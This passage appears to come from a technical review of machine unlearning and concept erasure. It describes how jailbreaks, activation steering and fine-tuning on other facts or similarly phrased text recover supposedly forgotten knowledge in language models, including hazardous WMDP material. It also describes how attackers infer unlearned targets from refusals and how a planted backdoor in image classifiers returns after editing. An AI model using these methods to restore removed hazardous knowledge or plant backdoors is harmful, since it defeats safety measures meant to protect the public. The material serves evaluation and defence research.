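When the goal is ignorance, the attacker with the least access can only send prompts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which rephrasing a question, translating it or adding a jailbreak brought back supposedly forgotten information.

Their own experiments use harmless facts from TOFU, a benchmark with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made a model forget ten of these authors and then asked it for the names. When they also supplied the beginning of the answer, up to the word before the name, the model completed it correctly about 90% of the time, more often than when they only asked the question, so it had mostly unlearned how such an answer begins.

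An attacker who has the weights can also read the model's activations, or steer the model by shifting them while it writes. Deeb and Roger group steering with jailbreaks, as attacks that don't require knowing the removed facts beforehand. If such an attack recovers a fact the attacker couldn't have guessed, the model is not ignorant of it. A failed attack proves much less. For example, probes found almost nothing in the activations RMU had scrambled, but this didn't show that the knowledge was gone.

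### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Fine-tuning gives an attacker more power, but its results are easy to misread. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* proposes retraining the model on the forget set and adding up, over all the training steps, the gap between the model's error and the lowest error it could reach. The total measures how slowly the model relearns, but it can't show whether the model still had the knowledge before retraining began.

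Deeb and Roger solved this problem in 2024 by retraining on some facts and testing on others, the method by which they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy. They describe it as a contest. Let $T$ be the facts that the attacker has and $V$ the facts that the attacker wants. The developer applies an unlearning method $U$ to both sets and tries to find

$$U^* = \arg\min_U\ \max_{\text{Attack}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\big]$$

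where $\theta$ is the original weights and the average is over random ways of dividing the facts. The developer wants the best possible attack to recover as little of $V$ as possible. An experiment tries only a few attacks, so it shows the least that an attacker can recover and leaves the maximum unknown.

The method depends on $T$ containing no information about $V$. To check this, Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays reached at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four choices.

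They also tested whether unlearning had failed only because the methods try to protect the model's other abilities. They increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the facts the model was meant to keep had fallen to 25%. Retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material, so the need to protect other abilities wasn't the main obstacle.

Results differ for facts that a model has only recently learned. Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them. Retraining recovered less than 35% after two of the three unlearning methods, but it recovered a lot after RMU. Many tests of unlearning use freshly taught facts because researchers can easily control what the model knows about them. Such tests may make a method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from the original training.

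Retraining could also miss hidden facts if each were concealed in a different part of the network, because recovering some would not help recover the rest. To test whether selective hiding defeats the attack, Deeb and Roger trained a model to withhold some birthdays while giving others. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays had dropped to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. This suggests the attack can work against selective hiding, but they built the model for this test and note that natural cases may differ.

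### Relearning from harmless text

A model can also regain forgotten knowledge when nobody is trying to recover it, for example when a customer fine-tunes it on harmless text. This effect is known as *benign relearning*. Earlier work attributed it to similarity in topic between the fine-tuning text and the forgotten material. If so, after a model has unlearned Harry Potter, fine-tuning on text about Harry Potter should restore more of that knowledge than text about wizards in general, and meaningless filler should restore the least.

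Yoon and colleagues found a flaw in the evidence. The three sets of text differed in size, so the model received more training updates from some than from others. When they used an equal number of updates and compared the best score at any step, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" dummy text did about as well as text about Harry Potter.

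They suspected the form of the sentences mattered more and tested this on the ten forgotten authors. The first set of fine-tuning text contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same style as the forgotten questions. The table gives the share of forgotten names that the model produced again.

| Fine-tuning steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, same kind of question |
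|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The names appear in the first set but not in the second, so the model can't have learned them from the second. The researchers confirmed this with a model that had never been trained on the ten authors. It produced none of the names after either kind of fine-tuning. The percentages are coarse because there are only ten authors, but the contrast is large.

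Their explanation is that unlearning suppresses the standard phrasing of an answer more than the name at the end of it. Fine-tuning on similar questions restores the phrasing, and the name returns with it. When they then rewrote the questions to be forgotten in many different forms and ran 50 steps of unlearning on these versions, the names didn't return.

TOFU's authors are invented, so the model had learned about them by fine-tuning, which is the case Deeb and Roger warn about. But the result also held for Harry Potter, whom the model knew from its original training. Questions about Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes, written in the same style as the forgotten questions, restored the answers, sometimes to the original level. Passages about Harry Potter had little effect, although they contained answers to half of the questions.

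This is awkward for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. They can reject training data about a forbidden topic, but rejecting data for its familiar sentence structure is much harder to justify.

### Why relearning works

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the cause inside a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They recorded its activations on the forget set and found that a few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along these directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Unlearning changed the activations less along minor directions, where they vary little, but retraining also reversed a smaller share of the change.

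With a simplified model of training, they derive how much of the change along direction $k$ an attacker reverses in $T_r$ steps:

$$\text{share reversed} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and $c$ is a positive constant. If an attack has reversed 95% of the change along a dominant direction, it has reversed only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation assumes that the attacker's text has the same dominant directions as the forget set. This fits the finding about sentence form, because one would expect dominant directions to represent phrasing that many examples share.

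Their remedy is to leave the dominant directions out of the unlearning objective, so the model has to change along the minor ones. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's attack on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%. In the table, "MLP Breaking" turns the outputs of some layers away from their original direction, and "CIR" is an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the weight updates.

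| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU, minor directions | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor directions | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The best combination holds up far better than RMU did and barely reduces general knowledge, with the model's MMLU score falling from 65.1% to 64.7%. Much of the improvement comes from the earlier technique, though, since targeting minor directions made almost no difference to RMU alone. The choice of directions matters when CIR is used, because leaving out random directions instead of the dominant ones gave 37.6% after retraining.

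It is less clear that the knowledge is gone. By the formula, a change along a minor direction takes longer to reverse, so a longer attack might reverse it. Xiao and colleagues also argue that the attacker's updates along these directions would largely cancel out, but they designed the method to resist retraining and tested it mainly against that. They leave jailbreaks and storing the weights at lower precision to future work. A score of 31.6% therefore shows that this attack mostly failed, not that the weights no longer contain the answers. That result is still valuable to a developer who publishes weights.

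### Retrieval

An attacker may also connect the model to a search engine or a collection of papers. This puts the missing facts in the prompt, where a capable model can use them, as the filtered models did when researchers gave them the relevant abstracts. A correct answer obtained this way does not show whether the weights contain those facts. Testing for ignorance requires asking the same question without the documents.

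### Working out what was removed

Unlearning can also reveal the information it was meant to remove. Suppose a clinical AI assistant must no longer connect a patient with HIV treatment. If it answers other questions about her but refuses to say whether she received HIV treatment, anyone who notices the refusal can guess that she did.

*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an outsider could find questions that a model refuses to answer after unlearning. The attacker can only send prompts and read the answers. They don't know what the model has unlearned, but they have a set of questions that the model is still supposed to answer. They take names and types of question from this set and search for combinations that the model refuses unusually often.

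They tried this with three unlearning methods, three language models and three benchmarks. When the model had unlearned one person, or one relation between two parties, the attack identified the target in every run. It then reconstructed 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the benchmark, but at least a third of the questions it proposed were wrong. On TOFU it needed 5,000 prompts out of about 804,000 possible combinations. When the model had unlearned two people, the attack ranked both above everyone else but sometimes got the number of unlearned people wrong.

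Au and colleagues distinguish *content leakage*, where the model gives the removed answer, from *target leakage*, where an attacker learns what somebody wanted removed. Target leakage can occur without content leakage. On one benchmark, models unlearned with NPO revealed nothing of the forgotten answers by the usual measure of word overlap, but the attack still reconstructed 96% of the questions. Target leakage therefore doesn't prove that a model has failed to reach ignorance. A model might have lost every trace of a patient's treatment and still refuse in a way that reveals that somebody wanted it removed.

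A model that matched one never trained on the material would have no special refusals to find. The results are consistent with this. The attack reconstructed 78% of questions on average after LUNAR, a method that steers the model towards its normal response to things it doesn't know, compared with 94% and 97% after the other two methods. But even a perfect match wouldn't stop someone who had kept a copy of the earlier model and could compare the two models' answers.

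The attack is easier on these benchmarks than it would be in practice. The forgotten names also appear in the questions available to the attacker, and there are at most 223 names to search. With a model trained on much of the internet, the attacker would need some idea of where to look.

How much target leakage matters depends on the purpose of the unlearning. When the target is a patient or a confidential merger, its identity may be the whole secret. A developer who removes virology can usually say so in public, though an attacker could infer which step of a protocol is important if it is the only one the model refuses to discuss. The hiring company would presumably be glad to announce that its model ignores gender.

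## How success is measured for each goal

Tests for invariance compare a probe's accuracy with guessing, while tests for ignorance and data deletion compare the unlearned model with another model. If no probe can predict gender from the hiring company's vectors better than by guessing, the company has achieved invariance. But if a network has unlearned cats and no probe can tell its vectors for cats from those for other animals, the unlearning has probably gone too far, because a network that had never seen a cat would still encode cats differently from dogs and horses.

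| Goal | Quantity measured | Reference point | Ideal value | Side effects to check | A test that misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Gaps between groups in the model's decisions; how well a new probe predicts the attribute | A guess that ignores the input, or one that uses only the task label | No gap, and a probe no better than that guess | Accuracy on the task, in each group | A linear probe scored on the data used to fit the eraser |
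| Ignorance | Accuracy on questions about the subject; training needed to bring the knowledge back | A model never trained on the subject | The same accuracy and the same training cost as that model | Neighbouring subjects, general ability, fluency | A low score on direct questions |
| Data deletion | Difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one, for example under membership inference | A model retrained without the forget set | No difference | Performance on the retained data, compared with the retrained model | Zero accuracy on the deleted examples |

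### Invariance: gaps between groups

Demographic parity and equalized odds both require a gap of zero between women and men, but a limited sample will rarely show exactly that. Suppose 100 women and 100 men enter a lottery in which everyone has a 45% chance. The standard error of the difference between the two selection rates is

$$\sqrt{2 \times 0.45 \times 0.55 / 100} \approx 0.07$$

so a gap of 7 percentage points is unremarkable, and about one lottery in twenty will show a gap of 14 points or more. Testing for equalized odds is noisier still, because it compares qualified women with qualified men, and only 30 of the 100 women in the pool are qualified.

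Gaps can also cancel out when averaged. A model that favours male surgeons and female nurses by the same amount has an average gap of zero. The biography test in LEACE avoided this by using the root mean square, which squares each profession's gap before averaging. But chance alone makes this measure positive, even for a perfectly fair model.

A gap also closes if the model gets worse for the group it used to serve better, so the company should check accuracy separately for women and men.

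### Invariance: probe scores

As He and colleagues point out, a linear probe trained and scored on the sample used to fit LEACE has, by construction, an AUROC of exactly 0.5, the value for guessing. If a clerical error had shuffled the gender column before the company fitted the eraser, LEACE would equalise the averages of two random groups. A probe trained on the shuffled column would still score 0.5, but the vectors would contain almost as much information about real gender as before. Because the probe scores 0.5 on this sample whether or not the eraser works, the score is no evidence of how well the eraser works on new CVs.

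Scoring the probe on new CVs provides evidence only about that probe. A neural network might still succeed, and so might an attacker who compares people with the same task label. An overall AUROC can easily miss the second kind of attack. In the chest X-rays, 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without show a collapsed lung. The overall AUROC is calculated from pairs of one patient with a tube and one without, and only about 20% of these pairs share a diagnosis (0.88 × 0.11 + 0.12 × 0.89). He and colleagues therefore score the attack within each diagnosis and average the results, but they warn that even this average can hide a diagnosis for which the attack works well.

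### Ignorance: benchmark accuracy

A model that knows nothing about a subject should get 25% of four-choice questions right, unless the choices contain clues to the answer. The choices in WMDP's biology questions reveal a lot. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. When they showed three language models the four choices without the question, the models picked the right one 50% to 55% of the time. One of the three is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its developer says its training text ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

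They made two repaired versions of the test. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868 of the original 1,273. For the second, they removed 197 questions that make sense only next to their choices, such as those with "all of the above", which left 1,076. They then had the model score each answer to these questions separately and took the one with the highest probability after correcting for length.

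The table shows how the multiple-choice scores of their own models change.

| Model | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unfiltered data | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

On the full test, the filtered models seem to have kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Much of this remaining advantage may come from skill at taking tests. The 868 questions still contain clues, because a question stayed in the set if even one of the three models guessed wrong. The published figures imply that these three models picked the right answer to 27% to 34% of the questions without reading them. The filtered models, which did read the questions, scored 34% to 35%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the model that guessed best was about ten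 times their size, but it fits the filtered models' chance-level results on the second repaired set.

A model could also score low because it is unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 100,000 multiple-choice texts, after screening out biology research. Both models gained about two points on the 868 questions, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the gap between them.

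The choice of question set also affects other models' scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72.4% on the full biology test and 46.3% on the second repaired set. A method that disrupts a model's test-taking on biology questions could therefore lower its score substantially without removing any biology knowledge. But a score far below 25% would be evidence of knowledge, since a model has to recognise right answers to avoid them so consistently.

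Tests for side effects need to cover both subjects related to the target material and unrelated ones. O'Brien and colleagues looked for general damage with the 53 MMLU subjects that have little to do with the filtered material, and for damage to related knowledge with school and college biology. A single average over all subjects would have hidden the harm RMU did to performance in virology and computer security.

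### Ignorance: recovery cost

*Recovery cost*, the amount of further training needed to bring a model's score back up, means little unless it is compared with the same measure for a model that never had the knowledge. A failed attack shows only that the defence held for that many training steps, and a longer attack might still succeed. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies that tried to recover biological knowledge by fine-tuning. The longest attack in each ran for between 8 and 3,000 steps, compared with 10,000 in their own study.

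Training a model without the subject is expensive. The contract for all of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs cost $476,000, for models well below the state of the art. Yoon and colleagues, who would reserve "unlearning" for data deletion, accept substitutes for such a model if researchers disclose them. If a model learned the material during fine-tuning, researchers can repeat only that stage without it. Otherwise they can use the last version saved before the material was introduced, or repeat the experiment on a smaller model.

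### What four benchmarks score

Besides WMDP, researchers often use the benchmarks MUSE, RWKU and TOFU, which tests knowledge of invented authors. Yoon and colleagues compared how the four benchmarks measure whether a model has forgotten something.

| Benchmark | What it scores | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | How probable the model finds the correct answer relative to wrong ones | yes |
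| MUSE | Six criteria, including verbatim recall, recall of facts, and signs that a text was in the training data | for signs of training data, but not for recall |
| RWKU | Answers about real-world knowledge, including under adversarial prompts, and membership inference | no |
| WMDP | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects | no |

TOFU's main score comes from a statistical test of whether the unlearned and retrained models produce the same distribution of probability ratios. This test is close to the definition of data deletion, although several later papers have used TOFU's questions without the retrained model. MUSE scores recall with ROUGE-L, which measures how much the model's answer overlaps in wording with the correct one. Less overlap counts as a better result.

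Less overlap isn't always better for data deletion. A retrained model may get an answer partly right from other data, or invent a plausible one that shares some words with the correct answer. A model that refuses every question has no overlap, so it gets a perfect score despite behaving quite unlike the retrained model. A model can also have low overlap and still retain the knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that models treated with gradient ascent or NPO stopped producing the target sentence but still expressed its content in other words.

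RWKU and WMDP measure how much knowledge a model withholds or lacks, which is what the developer of the chat model cares about. But without a reference model, neither benchmark can distinguish withheld knowledge from missing knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues similarly say that whether a method should meet all of MUSE's criteria depends on the problem it is meant to solve.

### Data deletion: membership inference

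*Membership inference* is an attack that tries to determine whether a given example was in the training data, typically by checking whether the model's error on that example is unusually small. It suits data deletion because the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the deleted examples. The attack should therefore do exactly as well on those examples as it would against a model retrained without them.

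Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) tried this on 256 small image classifiers in *Forgetting by Rewriting*. They trained each on 2,500 images, with settings that made it memorise them, and then deleted 250 images by an exact method. The attack's AUROC was 0.813 before the deletion and 0.501 afterwards, the same as against classifiers retrained from scratch.

The attack's score can also be too low. Another test used a simplified version of SalUn, a method that trains the model to give random wrong labels to the forget set, to make a larger network forget 100 random training photographs. The network's error was usually higher on the forgotten photographs than on photographs it had never seen, and the AUROC was 0.057, compared with 0.486 for retrained networks. An attacker who guessed that the photograph with the higher error was the forgotten one would be right for 94% of pairs.

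Even exact deletion doesn't hide the fact of deletion. When the attacker could compare the small classifiers before and after deletion, the AUROC rose to 0.953 for the batch of 250 images and to 0.9998 for a single image. The retrained model can't serve as the standard because publishing it next to the original would also reveal the deletion.

Membership inference is a poor test of ignorance. In the example with 1,000 papers on a dangerous technique, if a developer deletes the 20 papers she has found, the model may pass the test for all 20 even though it retains the technique from the other 980. Triantafillou and colleagues note that an attack which identified some of those other papers as training data would expose the failure. When the forget set contains texts the model was not trained on, as may happen with somebody else's model, there is no membership to detect even before unlearning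 begins. The test can also fail an ignorant model, because a model that has lost a protocol might still recognise the paper's title and author list.

For some models, a proof can replace these tests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers from 544 hand-designed filters and steps with exact formulas. For most of the calculation, deletion means subtracting from stored sums, as in Cao and Yang's method. The classifier also makes discrete choices, such as which label to give an unlabelled image. One can calculate the most that a deletion can shift the scores behind a choice, so only choices where the top scores are close need rechecking. In 2,400 deletion requests, the result always matched retraining up to rounding error. But with these filters the classifier correctly labelled only 49% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with about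 93% for an ordinary network.

### Why outputs cannot prove that knowledge is gone

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for ordinary networks, no score computed from a model's outputs can establish *deep forgetting*, meaning removal from the hidden layers as well as the answers. This includes accuracy, the success of any query-based attack, and the distance from a retrained model's outputs.

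The proof constructs a counterexample. Let $f$ be the original network and $h_f(x)$ the vector in its last hidden layer. Let $g$ be any other network, for instance a perfectly retrained one, which computes its output as $V h_g(x) + b$. Now put both hidden vectors side by side and connect the old one to the output with weights of zero:

$$\tilde g(x) = [\,V,\ 0\,]\begin{bmatrix} h_g(x) \\ h_f(x) \end{bmatrix} + b = g(x)$$

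The padded network $\tilde g$ gives the same output as $g$ for every input, so every output score is the same. But its hidden layer contains everything in the original's, and the best linear probe on it does at least as well as the best one on $f$.

Such a network would not arise by accident, but a cruder case is easy to produce. To make a digit classifier forget the digit 3, one can disable its output unit for 3. The researchers did this by setting the unit's bias to minus a billion, because with its weights and bias at zero, the classifier would still answer "3" whenever all its other scores were negative. The classifier then never answers "3", so its accuracy on 3s is zero. Its accuracy on other digits can only rise or stay the same, since it can no longer mistake them for a 3. The hidden layers are unchanged. A less artificial case is the bilingual model that had lost its Korean according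 to every output test, but then relearned it quickly.

Output tests are still useful despite the theorem, because a prompt that extracts the protocol shows that the model has it. A developer who gives users only a chat window may care little about features that have no connection to the output. The theorem matters for a developer who publishes the weights or allows fine-tuning, because further training can reconnect those features to the output. The theorem also allows exceptions, such as a linear model on known features, whose outputs on enough inputs completely determine its weights.

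### Comparing hidden layers with retrained models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose to probe every layer and compare the results with several networks retrained without the forgotten data. For a layer $\ell$, let $R_\ell(f)$ be the score of a probe on network $f$ and $\bar R_\ell$ the average score on the retrained networks. Then

$$\text{ProbeGap}_\ell(f) = \big|\,R_\ell(f) - \bar R_\ell\,\big|$$

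They report it with the range of the retrained scores, because retrained networks differ from one another. A method that scores above that range has left information behind, and one that scores below it has removed more than retraining would.

Of 14 methods tested for forgetting the digit 3, 12 brought accuracy on 3s down to 0.6% or less, so those 12 were nearly indistinguishable by their outputs. The table gives results for some of the 14 methods on two probes of the last hidden layer. The first probe trains a new output layer on all ten digits. The second fits a linear map from the network's hidden vectors after forgetting to the original network's hidden vectors, then uses the original output layer.

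| Network | 3s recognised | With a new output layer | With a map to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Retrained without 3s (range of five) | 0% | 94–96% | 47–71% |
| Output unit deleted | 0% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the other digits | 0% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| Edited with LEACE | 0% | 79.4% | 4.5% |

A network that has never seen a 3 still learns about curves and strokes from the other digits. Given a new output layer, it recognises 3s almost as well as the original network does, so zero probe accuracy is the wrong target for unlearning. The map from the unlearned network to the original distinguishes the methods more clearly, and by that measure fine-tuning did not remove everything the network had learned about 3s.

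For the LEACE edit, the attribute was "this image shows a 3", and the researchers changed the weights of the last hidden layer so that its input linearly guarded that label. The edited model fell below the retrained range on both probes. The same happened on a second dataset, of clothing, though only slightly with the new output layer. None of the 14 methods stayed inside the range on every probe.

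The result for cats was more extreme. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers removed the single direction in which the average cat differs from the average of the other images, which guards the label "cat" in the same sense as LEACE. With a new output layer, the edited network recognised 0% of cats, compared with about 66% for networks retrained without cats. The new layer had no linear way to distinguish cats, so some other class always got a higher score. The edit completely succeeded as concept erasure, but its accuracy on cats was about 66 points below that of a model that had never seen one, and someone who inspected the network could tell that it had been made to forget cats.

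Even complete erasure at one layer may not last to the next. In the digit classifier, after a related edit, a linear probe could explain only 1.4% of the variation in "is a 3" at the edited layer. One layer later, a probe could explain 46%, because the network's nonlinear step had made the remaining differences linear again.

### A backdoor that came back

In their main case study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 networks. They added a trigger to 450 of 45,000 training images and gave them the attacker's label, so the networks learned to assign any image with the trigger to that class. The trigger was a small white patch, a faint noise pattern or a slight warp. The defender had found only 45 of the 450 images.

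Retraining without those 45 images is perfect data deletion, but the attack still worked on 76% to 100% of images, depending on the trigger, because the network learned the attack just as well from the other 405. The right reference here is a network trained without any of the 450 images.

The researchers then edited one layer to remove the directions in which the known poisoned images differed most from clean ones, using a method related to LEACE that can remove several directions. The edit reduced the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8% and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the network was nearly clean as measured by its outputs.

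They next trained the edited networks a little further, using 120 clean and 8 poisoned images at each step, and did the same with networks that had never been poisoned. The table gives the attack's success on validation images.

| Trigger | Network | Before | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Edited | 1% | 3% | 98% | 99% |
| Patch | Never poisoned | 1% | 1% | 4% | 20% |
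| Noise | Edited | 9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise | Never poisoned | 0% | 1% | 88% | 98% |
| Warp | Edited | 6% | 10% | 66% | 91% |
| Warp | Never poisoned | 1% | 2% | 8% | 49% |

The backdoor returned within one to ten steps, much faster than clean networks learned it. Probes located the patch in the layers before the edit. When an output layer was fitted directly to those earlier layers, the trigger determined its prediction on 60% and 81% of images, compared with 6% and 4% in clean networks.

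The rows for clean networks are essential for comparison. A clean network learns the noise trigger in five steps, so the trigger's return in an edited network within five or ten steps would prove little. Only its return after a single step shows that the edited network had kept something.

The two kinds of internal test can also give conflicting results. SalUn completely removed the noise trigger's effect on the outputs, and after five recovery steps the attack worked on only 50% of images, fewer than in a clean network. By the recovery test, SalUn had done better than never training on the trigger. But with a new output layer on SalUn's hidden vectors, the trigger worked every time, compared with 58% for a clean network. The information was still in the hidden vectors, and SalUn had presumably made the network slower to use it.

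These are small image classifiers, and the researchers tested no language models. One could make a similar comparison with O'Brien and colleagues' published models by applying RMU to the unfiltered version and comparing each layer with the filtered version, which has the same design. They suggest using their models to test unlearning methods, though the match would be imperfect because the filter also removed some harmless documents.

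### Whether output tests are enough for invariance

The argument against output tests doesn't apply to invariance of outputs. Demographic parity and equalized odds are conditions on a model's decisions, so two models that make the same decision about every applicant either both meet them or both fail. If the company added hidden features that encode gender to a fair scoring model without changing its decisions, the selection rates would stay the same. The company's tests still have limits. The sample may be too small, next year's applicants may differ, and counterfactual invariance is hard to test because nobody observes the same applicant with another gender. The company must also test the output that people use. If recruiters see a score instead of a decision, equal selection rates at one cut-off are not enough, because the rates could differ at another.

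The argument does apply to invariance of representations. The padded model's scores would be independent of gender, but a probe could still recover gender from its last hidden layer. Output tests can therefore disprove this kind of invariance but not confirm it. If a score computed from the vectors alone depends on gender, the vectors must depend on it too.

For the company, the right target is a probe that predicts gender no better than chance on new CVs. Comparing layers with a retrained model would not help. The natural reference would be a model trained on CVs without names and pronouns, but the test with synthetic CVs showed that most people's gender can still be inferred from such CVs. It might also be inferred from a model that matched this reference.

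## Where papers treat the two goals as one

Researchers who remove gender bias from a classifier and those who remove virology knowledge from a chat model both call their work "unlearning" or "concept erasure". The shared vocabulary is mostly harmless, but it causes problems when researchers claim to pursue one goal but measure the other. This happens less often than you might expect from the vocabulary.

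### "Unlearning" as a name for invariance

In 2018, Alvi and colleagues wrote about unlearning gender, and other groups have since used the word in the same way. Dinsdale and colleagues applied it in 2021 to the effects of different scanners on brain images, where a network should give the same answer whichever machine produced the image. The 2022 paper on recommender systems has its target, "protected user attributes", in its title. Readers are unlikely to take either of these last two aims as a promise that the model lacks some piece of knowledge.

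Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, borrow a method from data deletion as well as the word. Their goal is counterfactual fairness, and they measure how much a prediction changes on average when the attribute is switched. They first estimate how much each training example contributes to this bias. Then they remove the estimated influence of the $K$ worst examples from the weights $\theta$ in one step:

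$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_{k=1}^{K} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_k)$$

Here $\nabla L(z_k)$ is the gradient of the model's error on example $z_k$, and $H$ describes how the average error curves around the current weights. This is approximate data deletion, with the $K$ worst examples as the forget set.

A faster version uses pairs of examples from outside the training data that match except for the attribute, and it deletes nothing. In a test on coloured digits, removing the influence of training examples took 37 seconds, raised accuracy from 65.2% to 90.7% and lowered the bias from 0.37 to 0.12. Using the outside pairs took 0.06 seconds and gave an accuracy of 90.4% and a bias of 0.11. The improvement evidently doesn't depend on forgetting any data.

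The model also does not become ignorant of the attribute. Chen and colleagues change only the last layer, so a probe on the earlier layers would find as much information about gender as before. But they say openly that they are extending unlearning to bias, and their conclusions concern predictions, so the term "unlearning" is not misleading here.

Their choice of counterfactual matters more. For census income records, they flip the gender entry and keep all the others. In one comparison, they report a remaining bias of only 0.002 by this measure and a demographic parity gap of 0.14. The model had almost stopped using the gender entry, but its predictions still differed between women and men, presumably because of entries such as occupation.

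### A definition that promises ignorance

In *Don't Forget Too Much*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) adapt a definition of data deletion so that it applies to a feature, such as gender or an open mouth, instead of to deleted examples. After "feature unlearning", the model should perform "as though it had never seen" the feature in any of its training data. That describes a reference model, as the definitions of deletion and ignorance do.

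One of their experiments shows how hard it is to find this reference model. They wanted a classifier for baldness that had never learned about open mouths. Fine-tuning it only on faces with closed mouths didn't help, because those images still contain mouths. So they removed those images too, which left no images and an accuracy of zero. Gender in a collection of CVs poses the same problem, because every applicant has a gender and so the examples that show the attribute make up the whole dataset.

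Xu and colleagues rightly conclude that deleting examples is too blunt a way to remove a feature, but this conclusion also leaves their own definition without a clear standard of comparison. They don't compare against a network trained from scratch on faces with the mouth masked, which could have served as that standard.

Their method trains one network to mask the feature in each image while an adversary tries to detect it in the masked image. They then fine-tune the classifier on masked images and expect it to forget the feature gradually. As evidence, they show that the adversary's accuracy falls. But the adversary receives only the masked images, not the classifier's weights or internal vectors, so its failure shows that the mask works against this adversary, but not whether the classifier has forgotten the feature.

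To support fine-tuning over retraining, they made a network forget the digit 3, then tried to reconstruct images of a 3 from it and ran a membership inference attack. Both attacks became less effective as fine-tuning went on. But a digit is a class with its own examples, which can be left out when retraining, so the experiment provides little evidence about forgetting a feature that every example has.

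Feature unlearning has also been presented as a remedy for bias. The test used skewed training sets. In one, 16,000 of 18,000 women had their mouths open, compared with 2,000 of 18,000 men, so a classifier for open mouths could rely on gender. During unlearning, the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds shrank while the classifier's precision hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the same images without masks did not reduce the bias.

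This is reasonable evidence that the method reduces bias. But Xu and colleagues conclude that it "removes all information about the feature that creates bias", and gaps between groups can't show that, because a classifier can treat women and men alike while its hidden layers still encode gender. This is the only case in this section where the mismatch clearly affects the conclusion.

### Sensitivity and a second test

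Gu, Ong and colleagues (2024) make a similar promise in *Ferrari* and support it better. They work on *federated learning*, where several clients train a shared model without pooling their data. A client asks for a feature to be removed, such as the mouth region in photographs or marital status in census records, so that the model "does not retain any information" about it.

Their main measure is *feature sensitivity*:

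$$s = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,\frac{\lVert f(x) - f(x+\delta)\rVert}{\lVert \delta\rVert}$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ an input and $\delta$ random noise that affects only the feature. If $s$ is small, the output hardly changes when that part of the input changes. Their method, also called Ferrari, trains the model to make $s$ small.

They interpret a small $s$ as a sign that the model has not memorised the feature, but $s$ measures a local kind of invariance, which doesn't limit what the weights contain. This local invariance is also narrower than invariance to the attribute, because a model may ignore the entry for marital status and still infer from the other entries who is married.

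But they also ran a model inversion attack, which tries to reconstruct the removed feature, and compared the result with a model retrained without that feature. The table gives their figures for the mouth region in celebrity photographs.

| Measure | Original model | Retrained model | Ferrari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Success of the inversion attack | 84% | 48% | 51% |
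| Accuracy on the task | 94.9% | 79.5% | 92.3% |

The attack does only slightly better against Ferrari than against the retrained model, and the results are similar for census records, medical records and names in film reviews. These results give the claim about information some support that doesn't depend on sensitivity, but they cover only this type of attack.

The last row is harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues present the higher accuracy as an advantage over retraining, which it is for the client. But if the goal were to match the retrained model, a difference of 13 percentage points would count against the method. The retrained model may also not be a good standard, because covering part of a face disturbs training. In their example, noise over the mouth lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 75.5%, and a black box lowered it to 68.4%.

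Some papers apply the same method to backdoors and to bias but judge each by a different test. For backdoors, the model should stop giving the attacker's label. For bias, it should be equally accurate on skewed and balanced data. These papers use one name for three tasks, but the different tests keep most of their conclusions separate.

### "Concept erasure" as a name for ignorance

Conversely, the phrase "concept erasure" has been used for invariance and then for ignorance. In the LEACE paper, it means changing a representation so that a predictor can't recover an attribute from it. Gandikota and colleagues use it for ELM, their method of making a language model write as a novice would about a dangerous subject. They describe the task as "removing all information about a dangerous concept" and give biological weapons as the example.

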